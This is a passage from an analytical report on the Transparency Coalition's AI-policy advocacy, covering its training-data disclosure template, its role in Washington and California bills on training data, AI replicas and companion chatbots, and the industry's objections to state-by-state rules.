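When Gillam profiled Jaisimha in April 2024, the coalition's focus was training data. Eleveld spoke about it a month later at a business and government conference in Seattle, according to Transparency Coalition's *TCAI argues for AI openness and accountability at 2024 Nordic Innovation Summit* (2024). He told the audience that OpenAI was disregarding the privacy laws of 17 states by collecting all the data it could. He also mentioned two datasets of books that, according to a lawsuit by the Authors Guild, OpenAI had used for training and then deleted. Eleveld concluded that the company "wanted to hide something." The deletion doesn't prove that, but it helps his case for disclosure, because a published summary of the datasets would still be available after they were deleted.

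The coalition was already starting to work on AI outputs (the text, images, audio and video that a system produces). *AI Safeguards* proposes, as first steps, that developers describe the data behind a model and that consumers be told when someone has used AI to create or alter what they see or hear. The Action Fund reported that it gave California legislators information in 2024 on SB 942, a law that requires generative AI providers to mark their output and offer tools for detecting it.

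Chatbots and children's safety became prominent in the coalition's work later. In a report on 2025, Transparency Coalition counted 73 new AI laws in 27 states and found that deepfakes and chatbots were legislators' main concerns in both Republican and Democratic states. The coalition probably followed legislators toward these subjects at least as much as it led them. A chatbot that harms a child is also much easier to explain to a committee than dataset licensing.

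The founders began with Washington and California partly because many AI companies have headquarters there, which gives those states' laws a wider effect. For 2024 and 2025, the Transparency Coalition named ten priority states: California, Washington, Utah, Texas, Tennessee, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Colorado. But the Action Fund's 2024 return describes work on particular bills only in Washington and California, so most of the expansion probably came later.

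In 2026 the coalition went beyond the ten. The Hawaii edition of CalMatters' database records it at three hearings on conversational AI, two on HB 1782 in February and March and one on SB 3001 on April 1.

### Publications and the data template

By April 2024 the coalition's website had a tracker where people could look up AI bills in their own state. The coalition has since added regular legislative updates, the charity's report on privacy harms, the 30-page guide to the laws of 2025 and a set of model bills for 2026, including one on the use of people's likenesses. The model bills may matter most, because a legislator with a single aide can introduce one with few changes, while someone would still have to draft a bill based on a report.

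The coalition's most technical product is a form for describing training data, which Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* offers as a free download. It has 16 fields:

- Five identify the dataset by name, owner, description, size and category, such as web text or music.
- Two give the type and name of its license, and two more give the periods in which the developer collected and used the data.
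- Four cover personal information. The developer states whether the dataset contains any, whether people opted in, what kind of agreement applied and whether it made the information anonymous before training.
- Two cover copyright, including whether the developer relies on a commercial license or on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.
- One records the use of synthetic data, which a computer has generated.

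The form has separate fields for details that a general summary can blur. If a developer said that people had agreed to the use of their information, for example, the separate fields for opt-in and type of agreement could show a reader that the "agreement" was a clause in the terms of service. The form is weaker on copyright. "Fair use" is an acceptable answer, so a developer that had never paid for a book could complete the form honestly without changing its practices. A crawl of the web also contains work by a vast number of owners under many different licenses, which hardly fits in one field for owners and one for licenses.

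The coalition compares the form to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a technology company's security. The comparison holds only if somebody checks the answers, and the coalition wants third-party auditors to do that. It also argues that a legal requirement would let consumers and competitors act against a developer who lied, though they would first have to discover the lie.

### Two early successes

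The coalition's first claimed success is SB 5838, which created Washington state's AI task force and became law in March 2024. Gillam calls it "a significant victory" for the coalition because the task force must consider how to regulate training data. According to the Action Fund's return, the group worked with legislators to include language on training data in the bill.

The law's passage is a matter of public record, but the account of the coalition's part in its wording comes from the coalition itself. Gillam's profile draws on Jaisimha, who also signed the return. The claim is believable because the founders had been meeting Washington legislators since late 2023, and a line in a task force's mandate is a small request for a legislator to grant. That also makes it a modest victory, since having a task force consider the subject doesn't require any developer to disclose anything.

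The Action Fund claims less about AB 2013. It reports meeting California legislators and their staff to provide "ongoing information and expertise" on several bills, and notes that AB 2013 and SB 942 became law in September 2024, but it doesn't claim to have written any part of either. Even with Eleveld's testimony, which the coalition also reports, this doesn't show whether AB 2013 would have failed or looked different without the group. An early draft containing the coalition's language, or a statement from the bill's author, would be much stronger evidence of its influence. AB 2013's disclosure requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists the bill among California's signed AI laws.

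### The testimony record

Later bills are better documented. CalMatters lists nine appearances by the coalition before California committees, five in 2025 and four in 2026. Two of the 2025 hearings concerned AI imitations of people. The other three concerned automated decisions, human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, and the protection of personal information in high-risk systems. Judging by their titles, none of the eight bills listed was mainly about disclosing training data. The four bills from 2026 had mixed outcomes.

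| 2026 bill | Subject | Coalition's recorded role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1142 | AI replicas of people on large platforms | Sponsor | Held in committee, May 14 |
| SB 1111 | Applying likeness and impersonation laws to AI replicas | Listed supporter | Became law, September 30 |
| SB 300 | Sexual content from companion chatbots | Listed supporter | Moved to inactive file, August 30 |
| SB 903 | AI in mental health care | Appeared at a hearing | Vetoed, September 30 |

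This record counts the coalition's appearances but doesn't measure its influence. The times CalMatters gives appear to cover the committee's whole discussion of a bill, so they don't show how long the coalition's witness spoke. The record also omits private meetings with legislators' aides, which might matter more.

SB 903, for example, would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots and restricted how therapists use AI. CalMatters reports that the coalition was at the bill's July 1 hearing, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) doesn't list it among about 20 registered supporters. The committee also heard SB 300 that day, so the coalition's witness may have come for that bill and spoken briefly on this one. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 before the governor vetoed it,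 according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

SB 300 would have tightened SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Under SB 243, operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots producing sexually explicit images for users they know to be minors. SB 300 would have required operators to prevent such images outright and extended the duty beyond images. *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the coalition as one of five supporters.

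TechNet, a technology trade group, and two other business associations called the change premature because nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice. They also pointed out that users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so one failure could make a company liable no matter how careful it had been. The committee's staff agreed with that reading of the bill, but replied that if companies faced that much liability, it raised serious questions about whether their products were safe for minors.

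The Senate had passed SB 300 by 38 to 0, and two Assembly committees approved it. An Assembly member then had it moved to the inactive file just before the session's deadline for passing bills, according to Digital Democracy's *SB 300* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 300, also wrote a broader chatbot bill, SB 1119, which became law in 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The new law may have made SB 300 less pressing.

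The coalition's influence is clearest in SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, a California bill that failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1142 (Becker)* (2026), lists the coalition as the bill's sponsor, which in California usually means the outside group that proposed a bill or helped to draft it. The analysis includes a statement from the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, and the coalition's own argument. Whole sentences are identical in both, so Becker's office and the coalition evidently worked from a common text.

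SB 1142 would have let people revoke access to their AI replicas on certain large platforms, and required platforms to deal with reports of unlawful replicas within 48 hours. Opponents objected that platforms would remove material before a court had found it unlawful, and would delete parody and news to be safe. The coalition called the duties "reasonable and technically feasible," which doesn't answer the free speech objection. The committee's staff thought the bill would likely restrict some protected speech, and cited a federal court that had blocked a California law on election deepfakes for being too broad. Becker agreed to drop most of the removal provisions and have platforms act on court orders instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill anyway, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026).

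Senator Ashby's SB 11, on which the coalition appeared twice in 2025, would have required a warning to users about misusing AI replica technology. The governor vetoed it because he doubted that a warning would deter impersonators. Ashby returned in 2026 with a simpler bill, SB 1111, which became law. It applies existing laws on likeness and impersonation to AI replicas and, as Digital Democracy's *SB 1111* (2026) summarizes it, contains no warning requirement. California Legislature's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* lists the coalition as one of three supporters and notes that the committee had received no timely opposition. Trying again seems to have worked, although the bill may not have needed much help because it had no organized opponents.

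### Objections from industry

Companies that operate nationally object to following different rules in each state. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, including Hawaii's SB 3001, which is already in effect, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws share themes such as telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to people in crisis, but they differ significantly in which products they cover and what providers must do. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and describes the result as increasingly fragmented.

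Eleveld acknowledges this burden on companies but replies that it leads the industry to ask for a national standard. The common themes in state laws reduce the burden somewhat, because a company can often build to the strictest version of a rule, but this is harder when states disagree about whether a product is covered at all. Five of the coalition's ten priority states are among the twelve with chatbot laws. The coalition's model bills could address the problem better than Eleveld's reply does, since companies would have fewer differences to track if states adopted the same text.

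The trade secret objection applies mainly to laws on training data. Finding and selecting good data is a large part of building a model, and a rival could learn from a list of sources. The coalition's closest reply is that a high-level description is easy to publish. That doesn't address secrecy, but AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, which probably reveals little. The coalition's own template would reveal more, because the owner, size and collection dates of each dataset could help a competitor obtain the same material. Developers could show those details to an auditor in confidence and publish less, which would fit the coalition's wish for third-party audits.

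Eleveld also rejects the broader complaint that regulation holds back innovation. He told the Seattle conference that guardrails were possible "without tamping down innovation," and Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president on the same panel, agreed that large language models need some guardrails. A company gives up little by agreeing to guardrails in general, but TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed three of the four California bills in the coalition's 2026 testimony record. They would have dropped their opposition to one of them, SB 903, if its author had made the amendments they wanted.
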